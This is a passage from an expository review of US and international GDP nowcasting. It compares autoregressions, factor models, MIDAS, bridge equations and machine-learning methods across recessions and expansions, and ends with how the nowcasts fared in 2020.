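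The recession dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation whose committee dates US business cycles. Forecast errors were much larger in recessions than in expansions. In expansions, neither the elaborate models nor the Blue Chip forecasters were more accurate than the simple autoregressions, although the DSGE model and a VAR with financial variables came fairly close. In recessions, most models did badly, and the factor model with Markov switching did best. The Blue Chip forecasts were comparable in accuracy, but the factor model better captured the timing and depth of the fall in output.

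These models used quarterly data and produced one forecast per quarter. A model that takes in monthly data during the quarter might do better in expansions too, so the result may not hold for nowcasting.

### A gain of 22% and the 14 quarters behind it

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino published a mixed-frequency model in 2015 that seemed to beat the AR(2) comfortably. It is a U-MIDAS regression with a Bayesian prior that pulls its many coefficients towards zero. The small version has five indicators: the ISM manufacturing index, payroll employment, industrial production, retail sales and housing starts. The large version has twelve, including share prices, interest rates and unemployment benefit claims.

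Siliverstovs (2019), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, ran the model again on the same data vintages and split the scores. The evaluation sample has 107 quarters, from 1985Q1 to 2011Q3, and 14 of them fall in the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. The target is the second GDP estimate. The model makes a nowcast at the end of the first week of each month of the quarter, and another a week after the quarter ends. These are the RMSEs for three of the four dates, in points of annualised growth:

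| Date of nowcast | Quarters scored | AR(2) | Five indicators | Twelve indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | All 107 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| | 93 in expansions | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| | 14 in recessions | 4.34 | 3.64 | 3.71 |
| Third month | All 107 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| | 93 in expansions | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| | 14 in recessions | 3.75 | 2.16 | 1.59 |
| After the quarter | All 107 | 2.07 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
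| | 93 in expansions | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| | 14 in recessions | 3.73 | 1.84 | 1.56 |

In nowcasts made after the quarter ended, the twelve-indicator model's RMSE was 22% lower than the AR(2) benchmark's over the whole sample. It was 58% lower in recessions and 3.5% lower in expansions. The 14 recession quarters account for about 90% of the total reduction in squared error. The five-indicator model had a larger gain in expansions, 7%, but only in this last nowcast. In the first three nowcasts of a quarter, neither model beat the AR(2) by more than 3% in expansions.

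The gain over the whole sample therefore depends heavily on how many recession quarters the sample happens to contain. If p is their share, then for any model

MSE over all quarters = (1 − p) × MSE in expansions + p × MSE in recessions

Here p, the share of quarters in recession, is 14/107, or 13%. If p changed but the errors within each phase stayed the same, the twelve-indicator model's gain would be 12% with one recession quarter in 20 and 32% with one in four.

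The share of recession quarters in the sample can also change which model ranks first. In the third month of the quarter, the twelve-indicator model had the lowest RMSE over the whole sample, but the five-indicator model and the AR(2) were both more accurate in expansions. The twelve-indicator model ranked first overall because it was much more accurate in recessions. If recessions had made up less than about 9% of the sample, the five-indicator model would have ranked first.

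Siliverstovs also used a running total to show when a model gains on its benchmark:

Cₜ = Σₛ (benchmark error² in quarter s − model error² in quarter s)

The sum runs from the first quarter of the evaluation sample to quarter t. A line that climbs steadily means the model is a little better in nearly every quarter. For both versions of this model, the line was roughly flat in expansions and jumped in recessions, with the largest jump in 2007–09.

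The AR(2) does badly in recessions because it can predict a bad GDP figure only after one has already appeared. In expansions, even past GDP helps little. Siliverstovs found that the historical mean was only about 1% less accurate than the AR(2) in those quarters, compared with about 20% in recessions. Growth in an expansion quarter probably differs from the average mainly because of short-lived movements that don't show up in past GDP or the monthly indicators.

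The rankings of individual indicators also differed between recessions and expansions. In models with one indicator each, housing starts were about as useful in recessions as payrolls or the ISM index. In expansions, the housing starts model was the least accurate of the twelve, worse than the AR(2).

The split also changed the assessment of stochastic volatility, a feature that lets the typical size of shocks drift over time. Carriero and his co-authors had found that it left the nowcasts about as accurate but improved the range of outcomes around them. The log score measures the quality of such a range. Here it is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. In the first month of the quarter, stochastic volatility lowered the five-indicator model's average score by 0.30 in expansions and raised it by 0.48 in recessions.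 After years of small shocks, the model's estimate of shock size was low, so its range for 2008Q4 was too narrow. The version with constant volatility had a wider range than necessary most of the time, which helped when GDP collapsed. Once the quarter was over and most of the indicators were available, stochastic volatility helped in recessions too.

Fourteen quarters are a small sample, and half of them fall in the 2007–09 recession. The 58% figure is therefore a poor guide to the gain in the next recession, which may have other causes and show up first in other indicators. The finding for expansions is more reliable because it is based on 93 quarters, though not every study agrees with it. Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, predicted GDP from other national accounts totals and found modest gains in expansions and larger ones in recessions. Siliverstovs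 later found the same asymmetry in his study of the New York Fed's nowcasts, which used a sample running into 2020.

### The same test on 216 series

Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, asked whether GDP was a special case. They predicted 216 quarterly US series, including employment, prices, interest rates and exchange rates, over 1985 to 2018. Their main model combined four lags of each series with five factors extracted from about 100 others, and the benchmark was an autoregression with the same four lags. They forecast the next one, two and four quarters using revised data, with no monthly data from the quarter being predicted.

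One quarter ahead, the factor model beat the autoregression for 39% of the series in expansions and 62% in recessions. Four quarters ahead, the shares were 24.5% and 69%. The factors helped only in recessions for roughly 45% of the series, and in both phases for about 20%. They helped most with production, employment and the national accounts, and hardly ever with exchange rates.

The relative RMSEs for GDP show how misleading the overall score can be:

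| Horizon | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Two quarters | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| Four quarters | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.76 |

At the four-quarter horizon, the factor model was more accurate than the autoregression over the whole sample, and the difference was statistically significant. But in expansions, which make up most of the sample, its RMSE was 23% higher than the autoregression's. A forecaster who adopted the factor model because of its published score of 0.91 would have had worse forecasts in most years, and the score would not have shown this.

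The asymmetry is clearly not limited to GDP. But the 216 series went through the same three recessions, so they are much weaker evidence than 216 independent tests would be. The losses in expansions are also larger than those of the mixed-frequency model, probably because the five extra coefficients add estimation error and the factors contain no information from the current quarter to offset this.

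### The Bank of England and the European Central Bank

An autoregression is easy to outperform in a recession. Central banks also had to choose which of the more complex models to rely on, and the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) appear to disagree about factor models.

*Gauging the globe* (Kindberg-Hanlon and Sokol, 2018) describes how the Bank of England nowcasts world GDP, weighting each country by its share of UK exports. The Bank uses a MIDAS model, a dynamic factor model and a mixed-frequency Bayesian VAR. Kindberg-Hanlon and Sokol scored the models from 2004 to 2017, with separate results for 2004–07, 2008–09 and 2010–17. According to Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn's summary, MIDAS excelled in normal times and the factor model was more effective in crises.

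Kindberg-Hanlon and Sokol write that the three models performed similarly, though they give the errors for each period only in a chart. They report that all three clearly beat the benchmark, an autoregression with one lag, in 2008–09, but that the benchmark was hard to beat in some other periods. They attribute this to shocks to individual countries mostly cancelling out in the world total, which keeps world growth steady and easy to predict until a shock hits every country at once.

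The Bank of England's earlier article *Nowcasting world GDP and trade using global indicators* (2013) reports a clearer change of ranking. From 2008 to 2012, models that combined several indicators had the smallest errors on average. But from 2010 on, models that used only the export orders index from a global survey of manufacturers were the most accurate.

Before 2015, the ECB used several versions of bridge equations alongside large dynamic factor models. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity at the ECB* (Bańbura and Saiz, 2020) reports that both types made large errors during the crisis and then overpredicted growth in the recovery, and that the factor models had worse problems. One cause was that the data covered services poorly while industry's share of the euro area economy was shrinking. Another was that surveys and figures such as industrial production behaved differently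 from each other during the crisis, which made it hard to estimate stable relations among many series. The factor models depended more on those relations than the bridge equations did.

After a review in 2015, the ECB rebuilt its models around two bridge equations. One relates GDP to industrial production and services output, and the other to business surveys. The ECB kept factor models in a smaller role, using them with Bayesian VARs to predict the missing months of the indicators. It also cut the number of monthly indicators to about 30, because more detailed data had not made the forecasts more accurate.

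The findings conflict less than they seem to. The Bank of England compared its factor model with MIDAS and a VAR, while the ECB compared its factor models with bridge equations. In a crisis, a factor model's accuracy could fall between that of MIDAS and that of a bridge equation, and both banks would be right. The targets also differ. World GDP is smoother than euro area GDP in normal times, and a worldwide slump is the kind of common movement that factors are designed to capture.

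The evaluation period also matters. The Bank's crisis results cover only 2008 and 2009, whereas the ECB was also dissatisfied with how its models performed in the recovery. A model that tracks a collapse well can still overpredict for years afterwards if the relation between surveys and output has shifted.

Hindsight probably matters more than any of these differences. The ECB's factor models were already in use when the crisis came, whereas Kindberg-Hanlon and Sokol tested a set of models years later, with revised data, and the choice of indicators and factors could reflect lessons from 2008. Bańbura and Saiz point out that the ECB's newer bridge equations have the same advantage for the years before 2015. Hindsight may also explain part of the dynamic factor model's lead over bridge equations in the test by Jansen and colleagues.

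No study has run the Bank's and the ECB's models on the same target, data and quarters, so this explanation remains untested. The evidence is too thin to support a rule that forecasters should use factor models in a crisis.

### Knowing that a recession has begun

Chauvet and Potter concluded that forecasters could gain a lot by using one model for normal times and another for abrupt changes. But nobody knows at the time which kind of quarter it is. The NBER announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, and in September 2010 that it had ended in June 2009. A forecaster who waited for these announcements would have used the wrong model for most of the recession and more than a year of the recovery.

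A low error in recession quarters alone also doesn't prove skill, because a model that predicted a slump every quarter would do very well in them. The error in expansions has to be low too. The twelve-indicator model roughly matched the AR(2) in expansions, so its success in recessions can't have come from predicting a slump every quarter.

This also weakens the objection, since a forecaster with such a model has no need to switch. Using it all the time loses almost no accuracy in expansions and gains a lot in recessions. But one quarter ahead, the factor model of Siliverstovs and Wochner lost slightly more in expansions than it gained in recessions, so knowing the phase would be valuable to a forecaster using it.

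A model can also estimate for itself whether the economy is in recession. A Markov-switching model can do this without the NBER's announcement, because it calculates the probability of a recession from the latest data and weights its forecasts accordingly. In Chauvet and Potter's test, such a model did best in recessions using only data available at the time, but the test included just two recessions. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2016) proposed a simpler version, which estimates the probability of a recession and then adds it to an autoregression with one lag.

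A forecaster could also switch models in response to something already observable, such as a sharp fall in a survey. Tests of conditional accuracy examine whether such information would have predicted which model was about to do better. But Siliverstovs' results suggest a limit to what switching can achieve. In the first month of a recession quarter, his indicator models beat the AR(2) by only about 15%. The large gains came in the third month, when the indicators already showed the downturn. A forecaster who recognised the recession in the first month would still have lacked most of the data behind those gains.

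The ECB averages forecasts instead of choosing one model. It combines two bridge equations with five models for the monthly indicators, and staff use the mean of the ten resulting forecasts as an input to the ECB's published projections. Bańbura and Saiz found that since 2005 the average had typically been as accurate as the best single model at the time, even though the best model kept changing. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. The ECB's bridge equations and factor models both overpredicted the recovery after 2009, so an average of the two would have done so too.

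## Machine-learning nowcasts tested before the pandemic

In the late 2010s, economists at several central banks began testing machine-learning methods for nowcasting GDP. These methods can use hundreds of indicators, select among them automatically and, in some cases, allow for nonlinear relationships. For quarters before 2020, the best methods usually had errors 10 to 30% smaller than those of simple benchmarks. Their improvement over factor models was smaller and mostly disappeared by the end of the quarter being predicted.

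### Lasso and elastic net

With more indicators than quarters, OLS can fit the past perfectly with infinitely many sets of coefficients, most of them useless for prediction. The lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) solves this by adding a penalty on large coefficients. Let xⱼ,ₜ now stand for the j-th of k indicators in quarter t, scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Over n quarters, the lasso minimises

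(1/n) Σₜ (yₜ − β₀ − β₁x₁,ₜ − … − βₖxₖ,ₜ)² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₖ|)

The forecaster sets λ, the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression uses the squares βⱼ² in place of the absolute values, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties:

λ[α Σⱼ|βⱼ| + (1 − α) Σⱼβⱼ²]

With α = 1 this is the lasso, and with α = 0 it is ridge regression. The difference is easiest to see when the indicators are uncorrelated. If b is an indicator's OLS coefficient and is positive, the solutions are

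- Lasso: b − λ/2, or zero if this is negative
- Ridge: b / (1 + λ)
- Elastic net: (b − αλ/2) / (1 + (1 − α)λ), or zero if this is negative

For λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, three invented coefficients change as follows:

| OLS | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The lasso and the elastic net drop the weakest of the three indicators, while ridge regression keeps them all. When several surveys move almost identically, the lasso tends to keep only one, and the one it keeps can change when a new quarter of data is added. The elastic net tends to spread the weight among the surveys.

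### The sparse-group lasso with MIDAS

A plain lasso ignores which coefficients belong to the same indicator. If each indicator enters with its last 12 monthly values, the lasso may keep payrolls for March and June but drop April and May. Using 12 months of 35 indicators also requires 420 coefficients, which is too many because no country has 420 quarters of GDP data.

Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, a paper published in a journal in 2022, dealt with both problems. As in MIDAS, they put the monthly weights of each indicator on a smooth curve. With u rising from 0 for the newest month towards 1 for the oldest, the curve is

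w(u) = c₀ + c₁(2u − 1) + c₂(6u² − 6u + 1) + c₃(20u³ − 30u² + 12u − 1)

The four terms are Legendre polynomials: a flat line, a sloping line, a curve with one bend and a curve with two. Each indicator needs four coefficients instead of 12. Unlike the exponential Almon lag, the combined curve is linear in its coefficients, which makes it easier to estimate, and it allows negative weights.

The four coefficients of an indicator form a group, and the penalty has a part for single coefficients and a part for groups:

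λ[α Σ|c| + (1 − α) Σ √(c₀² + c₁² + c₂² + c₃²)]

The first sum runs over all coefficients and the second over all indicators. The square root has a kink at zero, like the absolute value in the lasso, so the second sum can remove an entire indicator. The first sum can remove single terms from the curve of an indicator that stays. In simulations with samples of 50 to 200 quarters, this sparse-group lasso always had smaller errors than the plain lasso, and its advantage was largest in the shortest samples.

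### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree divides past quarters into groups and predicts the average growth of the group to which the new quarter belongs. At each step the algorithm tries every indicator and every cut-off value, and makes the split that reduces the squared error most. Suppose a survey stood at 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.4, −1.5 and −2.6 in six past quarters, and GDP growth was 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6%. These are the three best splits:

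| Split between survey values | Average growth above | Average growth below | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 and −0.4 | 0.60 | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| −0.4 and −1.5 | 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.13 |
| −1.5 and −2.6 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.50 |

The algorithm places the split between −0.4 and −1.5. It could then split each group again, perhaps using another indicator. The prediction is always an average of past growth rates, so a tree cannot predict a fall deeper than any in its sample, which mattered in 2020.

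A single tree can change completely when one quarter is added. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, and the algorithm grows each of them on a random selection of quarters and indicators. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of B trees is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B

With 400 trees, this is about 0.80σ² if ρ is 0.8 and 0.30σ² if ρ is 0.3. More trees would hardly lower it in either case. The random selection is meant to lower it by making the trees less alike.

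Boosting adds up small trees instead of averaging large ones. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors left by the trees before it, and adds only a fraction ν of the result:

new prediction = old prediction + ν × (new tree's prediction of the remaining error)

Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi (2018), in *Nowcasting New Zealand GDP Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, set the learning rate ν at 0.1 and used 15 trees. If such a model starts from average growth, it closes only 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, of the gap between average and actual growth, even when every tree fits the remaining errors perfectly. These settings limit overfitting, but they also keep predictions for unusual quarters too close to the average.

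### The LSTM neural network

A neural network passes the indicators through layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Estimation starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. A recurrent network also feeds its output for one month into the calculation for the next, but events many months back produce only tiny adjustments to the weights, so the network has a short memory.

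The long short-term memory network (LSTM) lengthens the memory with a cell c that carries information from month to month:

cₘ = fₘcₘ₋₁ + iₘc̃ₘ

hₘ = oₘ tanh(cₘ)

Here c̃ₘ is the new information and hₘ is the output. The forget gate fₘ, the input gate iₘ and the output gate oₘ are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the current indicators and the previous output. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 28% of a month's information remains in the cell after a year, compared with almost none at 0.5.

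Hopp (2021), in *Economic Nowcasting with Long Short-Term Memory Artificial Neural Networks (LSTM)*, compared an LSTM with a dynamic factor model for nowcasting world trade rather than GDP. The evaluation sample had 13 quarters, from 2016Q4 to 2019Q4. Hopp drew 100 random sets of 5 to 20 indicators for each target and estimated both models on each set. Because an LSTM's predictions depend on its random starting weights, Hopp averaged the predictions of ten networks. The LSTM's average RMSE was 15% lower than the factor model's for the volume of goods exports and 4% lower for both the value of goods exports and services exports. Many of the differences were statistically significant across the 100 sets, which is good evidence that the result didn't depend on the choice of indicators. But Hopp tested every set on the same 13 calm quarters, so the result is weak evidence about other periods.

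### Monthly data and the choice of settings

These methods need all the data at quarterly frequency, except for the LSTM and the MIDAS version of the lasso. The forecaster can average the three months, as in a bridge equation, or split each monthly indicator into three quarterly series, as in U-MIDAS. Splitting triples the number of variables. Hopp (2022) tried both in *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* and got smaller errors from splitting. The LSTM takes the months in sequence, so quarterly indicators have gaps in two months out of three. Hopp filled these gaps with the series average.

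Every method also has settings that the forecaster has to choose before estimation, such as λ or the number of trees. Choosing those that give the best nowcasts over the evaluation sample would use information from the future. The usual alternative is cross-validation within the estimation sample:

1. Divide the estimation sample into five blocks.
2. For each candidate setting, estimate the model on four blocks and predict the fifth. Repeat until every block has been predicted once.
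3. Take the setting with the smallest average error, estimate the model on the whole estimation sample, and nowcast the next quarter.

Some of these predictions use data from after the block they predict, but none uses data from the quarter being nowcast or later. Babii and colleagues made each block a run of consecutive quarters. Neighbouring quarters resemble each other, so if the algorithm left out single quarters at random, their neighbours would still be in the estimation data. The predictions would look too accurate, and the procedure would favour settings that are too flexible.

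The main tests used these procedures:

| Method and test | Monthly data | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, elastic net and boosting, New Zealand | Averaged | Mostly conventional values |
| Lasso and elastic net, Netherlands | Split into three series | Cross-validation before each prediction |
| Random forest, Netherlands | Split into three series | Cross-validation, then averaging over four sizes of training sample |
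| Sparse-group lasso, United States | 12 months on a curve | Cross-validation on five consecutive blocks |
| LSTM, world trade | Monthly sequence | Tuned on 2005Q2 to 2016Q3 |

Richardson and colleagues also tried choosing the settings by cross-validation, but it was slow and gave worse out-of-sample predictions than conventional settings. Rejecting it because of those predictions involved a little hindsight, although less than choosing each setting by its out-of-sample results would have.

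### Three tests that end before 2020

The Dutch study, *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024), appeared after the pandemic, but its evaluation sample ends in 2018.

| | New Zealand | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sample | 2009Q1–2018Q1 | 2002Q1–2017Q2 | 1992Q1–2018Q4 |
| Quarters | 37 | 62 | 108 |
| Indicators | 532 to 634 | 34, or 118 with financial and news data | 83 |
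| Type of test | Real time | Real time | Pseudo-real time |
| Benchmark | AR(1) | AR(1) | Historical mean |

All three samples end before 2020 and include at least part of the 2008–09 downturn.

In New Zealand, where the Reserve Bank had stored its old datasets, the nowcasts date from three to four weeks before the GDP release, when most indicators for the quarter were out. The relative RMSEs were:

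| Model | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.82 |
| Lasso | 0.84 |
| Boosted trees | 0.87 |
| Reserve Bank's existing set of statistical models | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.88 |
| Elastic net | 0.90 |
| Factor model | 0.95 |
| Ridge regression | 1.04 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.12 |

Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a set margin and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size. The nearest-neighbours method averages growth in the four most similar past quarters. The neural network is a simple one without memory.

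The best machine-learning methods were clearly more accurate than the factor model, but their RMSE was only about 5% lower than that of the Reserve Bank's existing models. In a sample of 37 quarters, no method's RMSE differed from the AR(1)'s by a statistically significant amount, although the neural network and support vector regression had significantly smaller mean absolute errors.

An average of all the machine-learning nowcasts had a relative RMSE of 0.81, better than any single model. Richardson and colleagues got 0.79 by setting the weights with a regression of actual growth on the nowcasts, but that regression appears to include the quarters it was scored on, so 0.81 is the safer figure. The journal version, *Nowcasting GDP using machine-learning algorithms* (Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi, 2021), reports significant improvements over both an autoregression and a dynamic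 factor model.

### The lead over factor models early and late in the quarter

The US and Dutch tests score nowcasts at several dates, and these show when machine learning helped. Babii and colleagues compared their method with the New York Fed's factor model using 34 of the Fed's own indicators, so differences in data should matter little. The target was the advance GDP estimate. These are the RMSEs relative to an AR(1):

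| Data up to | Sparse-group lasso | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Second month | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Third month | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The sparse-group lasso had a large and statistically significant lead in the first month but no meaningful lead in the third. Adding eight financial series and 76 series that track topics in the *Wall Street Journal* lowered its ratio to 0.67 in the second month but raised it to 0.78 in the first. The median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters was slightly better in the second month, with a ratio of 0.64.

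Most of this advantage came from the grouping and the curves. With the same 118 series, a plain lasso on unrestricted monthly values had ratios between 1.00 and 1.04, no better than the AR(1). The elastic net's ratios were between 0.91 and 0.99.

Kant and colleagues found a similar pattern over time. Their factor model is the one the Dutch central bank uses, and they averaged its nowcasts over 126 specifications instead of choosing the best one afterwards, as the earlier comparison by Jansen and colleagues did. The RMSEs relative to the historical mean were:

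| Date of prediction | Factor model | Lasso | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Second month | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Third month | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Second month after the quarter | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The random forest was the most accurate model early on, but its accuracy barely improved as data came in. The factor model was 10% more accurate by the end. Kant and colleagues found that the forest drew more evenly on different types of indicator and different dates in the quarter than the factor model or the lasso did. This helps when no single indicator is very informative about the quarter, but the forest probably gives too little weight to figures on actual production and sales once they are available.

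### Recession and calm quarters in the Dutch test

Kant and colleagues also scored the models separately by the state of the economy, which they took from an OECD recession indicator and adjusted by judgement. These are the results for nowcasts made in the third month of the quarter:

| Quarters scored | Number | Factor model | Lasso | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
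| Recessions | 22 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Moderate growth | 29 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Expansions | 57 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The four models scored about the same over the whole sample, but they did well in different quarters. The factor model was the most accurate in recessions but did worse than the historical mean in all other quarters. The random forest improved less on the historical mean in recessions and was the most accurate model in the other quarters. No model beat the historical mean in expansions, which make up more than half of the sample.

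The historical mean's RMSE was 1.20 points of quarterly growth in recessions and 0.39 in expansions, so the 22 recession quarters account for about two thirds of its total squared error. Those quarters also account for all of the factor model's gain over the mean and roughly 80% of the random forest's. As in Siliverstovs' US test, the ranking also depends on the share of recession quarters. The forest would have ranked ahead of the factor model with a smaller share and behind it with a larger one.

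The US test is less clear on this point. When Babii and colleagues excluded the financial crisis, the sparse-group lasso kept most of its advantage over the New York Fed's nowcasts, and the p-value for the overall test of that advantage rose only from 0.042 to 0.056. But they did not repeat the comparison with the AR(1), so their results do not show how much either model improved on that simple benchmark in calm quarters. The extra financial and news data helped most during the crisis.

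### Why short GDP series limit flexible models

Every coefficient has some estimation error, and the error grows quickly when there are many coefficients and few quarters. For a correct linear regression with k normally distributed indicators, no intercept and n quarters, the expected squared error of an out-of-sample prediction is

σ²[1 + k / (n − k − 1)]

where σ² is the variance of the part of growth that no indicator explains. The table shows how much estimation error raises the RMSE above σ:

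| Indicators | 60 quarters | 200 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12% | 3% |
| 40 | 76% | 12% |

With 40 indicators and 60 quarters, the forecaster would do better to leave out most of the indicators, even though all of them belong in the equation, because estimating so many coefficients from so few quarters adds error. Penalties, factors and averages of many trees reduce this estimation error but bias the predictions. The best balance between estimation error and bias depends on the number of quarters.

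Nonlinear methods need even more data because they also have to estimate the shape of each relationship. The neural network for New Zealand had ten nodes and about 550 inputs, giving about 5,500 weights, but the first estimation sample contained only 56 quarters. Richardson and colleagues averaged 50 networks to make the result more stable. Each group in their boosted trees had to contain at least eight quarters, so the first trees could have at most seven groups. A five-quarter recession had to share a group with milder quarters, which pulled its predictions towards their growth rates.

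### A simulated economy with 40 to 200 quarters

Real GDP series give each country only one short history. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn therefore simulated economies of different lengths, in which the true relation between the indicators and GDP is known. Five hidden factors drive GDP through a set of unobserved monthly series. The forecaster sees 120 monthly indicators, which depend on those five factors, on three others that have nothing to do with GDP, and on noise. There are three versions of the equation for GDP:

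- Linear: GDP is a weighted sum of monthly values of three unobserved series.
- Quadratic: the equation adds squares of one of these series.
- Interactive: it also adds products of pairs of series, so the effect of one depends on the level of another.

The researchers drew 500 datasets for each of nine lengths between 40 and 200 quarters. They estimated the models on 70% of the quarters in each dataset and scored them on the other 30%.

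The most accurate model in most cases was the three-pass regression filter, which Kelly and Pruitt introduced in 2015. Like a factor model, it condenses many indicators into a factor, but it gives more weight to those related to GDP. It has three steps:

1. For each indicator separately, regress GDP growth on the indicator over past quarters. The slope bᵢ measures how closely indicator i goes with GDP.
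2. For each quarter separately, regress the values of all the indicators in that quarter on their slopes bᵢ. The slope of this second regression is the factor for the quarter.
3. Regress GDP growth on the factor and on past growth, then put in the current quarter's factor to get the nowcast.

Suppose three indicators have slopes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and stand at −2, −1 and 0 this quarter. Across the three, the value falls by 5 for each unit increase in slope, so the factor is −5. It is strongly negative because the indicators most closely related to GDP have fallen most. If all three had fallen by 2, the factor would be zero, because the fall would be unrelated to the slopes. The last step estimates only a few coefficients, however many indicators there are.

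These are the average RMSEs relative to an AR(1) for the shortest and longest samples:

| Model | Linear, 40 | Linear, 200 | Quadratic, 40 | Quadratic, 200 | Interactive, 40 | Interactive, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass filter | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Elastic net | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Lasso | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
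| Bridge equation | 1.09 | 0.57 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| Dynamic factor model | 1.22 | 0.79 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Neural network | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

The elastic net outperformed the three-pass filter only in the linear economy with at least 120 quarters of data. Most countries have shorter GDP series, so the results for short samples are more relevant to them. The bridge equation improved even more with extra data, from worse than the AR(1) at 40 quarters to 43% better at 200.

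More surprisingly, the random forest and the neural network did not perform best in the nonlinear economies either. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn suggest that the three-pass filter can approximate some nonlinearity, and that the two algorithms fit shapes other than squares and products. The filter's lead was not statistically significant in the interactive economy.

Short samples probably don't fully explain the neural network's result. In the linear economy, its ratio was 1.01 at every sample length from 70 to 200 quarters, but a network that lacked only data should have improved with longer samples. The lasso and the elastic net received all 120 indicators, split by month, while the econometric models and the neural network received a shorter list that an automatic procedure had selected. That selection may explain part of the three-pass filter's lead.

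The simulated economy's coefficients and the typical size of its shocks also stay the same within each dataset, so Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn did not update the models as new quarters came in. Because all the shocks follow a normal distribution of constant size, a quarter like 2020Q2 practically never occurs. The simulation shows how much data each method needs in calm conditions, but not which would do best after a structural break.

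In a real economy, a longer sample is also more likely to contain such a break. The elastic net needed 120 quarters to rank first, and few economies keep the same relation between indicators and GDP for 30 years. Babii and colleagues limited the problem with a rolling window of 60 quarters. The algorithm in Woloszko's *Adaptive Trees* (2020) gives recent quarters more weight when it detects structural change. In pseudo-real-time tests on six large economies, three to 12 months ahead, it was generally more accurate than an AR(1), random forests and ordinary boosted trees. Both methods leave the model with less information about the past, including earlier recessions.

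## How the nowcasts went wrong in 2020

GDPNow and the New York Fed's factor model were both publishing nowcasts when the pandemic reached the United States, so their 2020 nowcasts did not benefit from hindsight. Both models missed the start of the collapse and later made large errors in opposite directions. These and other models erred partly because the collapse began in the last month of a quarter, surveys lost their usual relation to output, tree-based methods could not predict a fall deeper than any in their data, and lagged growth rates pointed to further decline when output was rebounding.

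### Two nowcasts of the second quarter

On 3 April 2020, the New York Fed's nowcast for 2020Q2 was only −0.4%, according to FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 slumps to -0.4%* (2020). Much of the country had already shut down, but no data for April existed yet. By 1 May the New York nowcast was −9.3% and GDPNow's was −16.6%. Merrill Lynch was forecasting a fall of 30% that day, according to Calculated Risk's *Q2 GDP Forecasts* (2020). Merrill Lynch's economists could take the closures into account directly, whereas the two models responded only to published data.

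After the employment report for April came out on 8 May, GDPNow fell from −17.6% to −34.9% (Atlanta Fed, 2020), and the New York nowcast fell from −9.3% to −31.2% (ForexLive, *NY Fed Nowcast plunges to -31.22% after jobs report*). The first official figure, published 12 weeks later, was −32.9%, so both nowcasts were within about 2 percentage points of it.

GDPNow then kept falling. Data on retail sales and industrial production lowered it to −42.8% on 15 May. On 29 May, new data on consumer spending and trade lowered it from −40.4% to −51.2%, with consumer spending accounting for almost 10 of those 11 points. It reached its low of −53.8% on 4 June. At that point the model still had to predict most of the data for May and June, and it underestimated how quickly the economy would recover, according to the Atlanta Fed (2021). As the data for those months came in, GDPNow rose to −35.5% on 9 July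 (Buehlmann, 2020) and −32.1% on 29 July (Xinhua, 2020).

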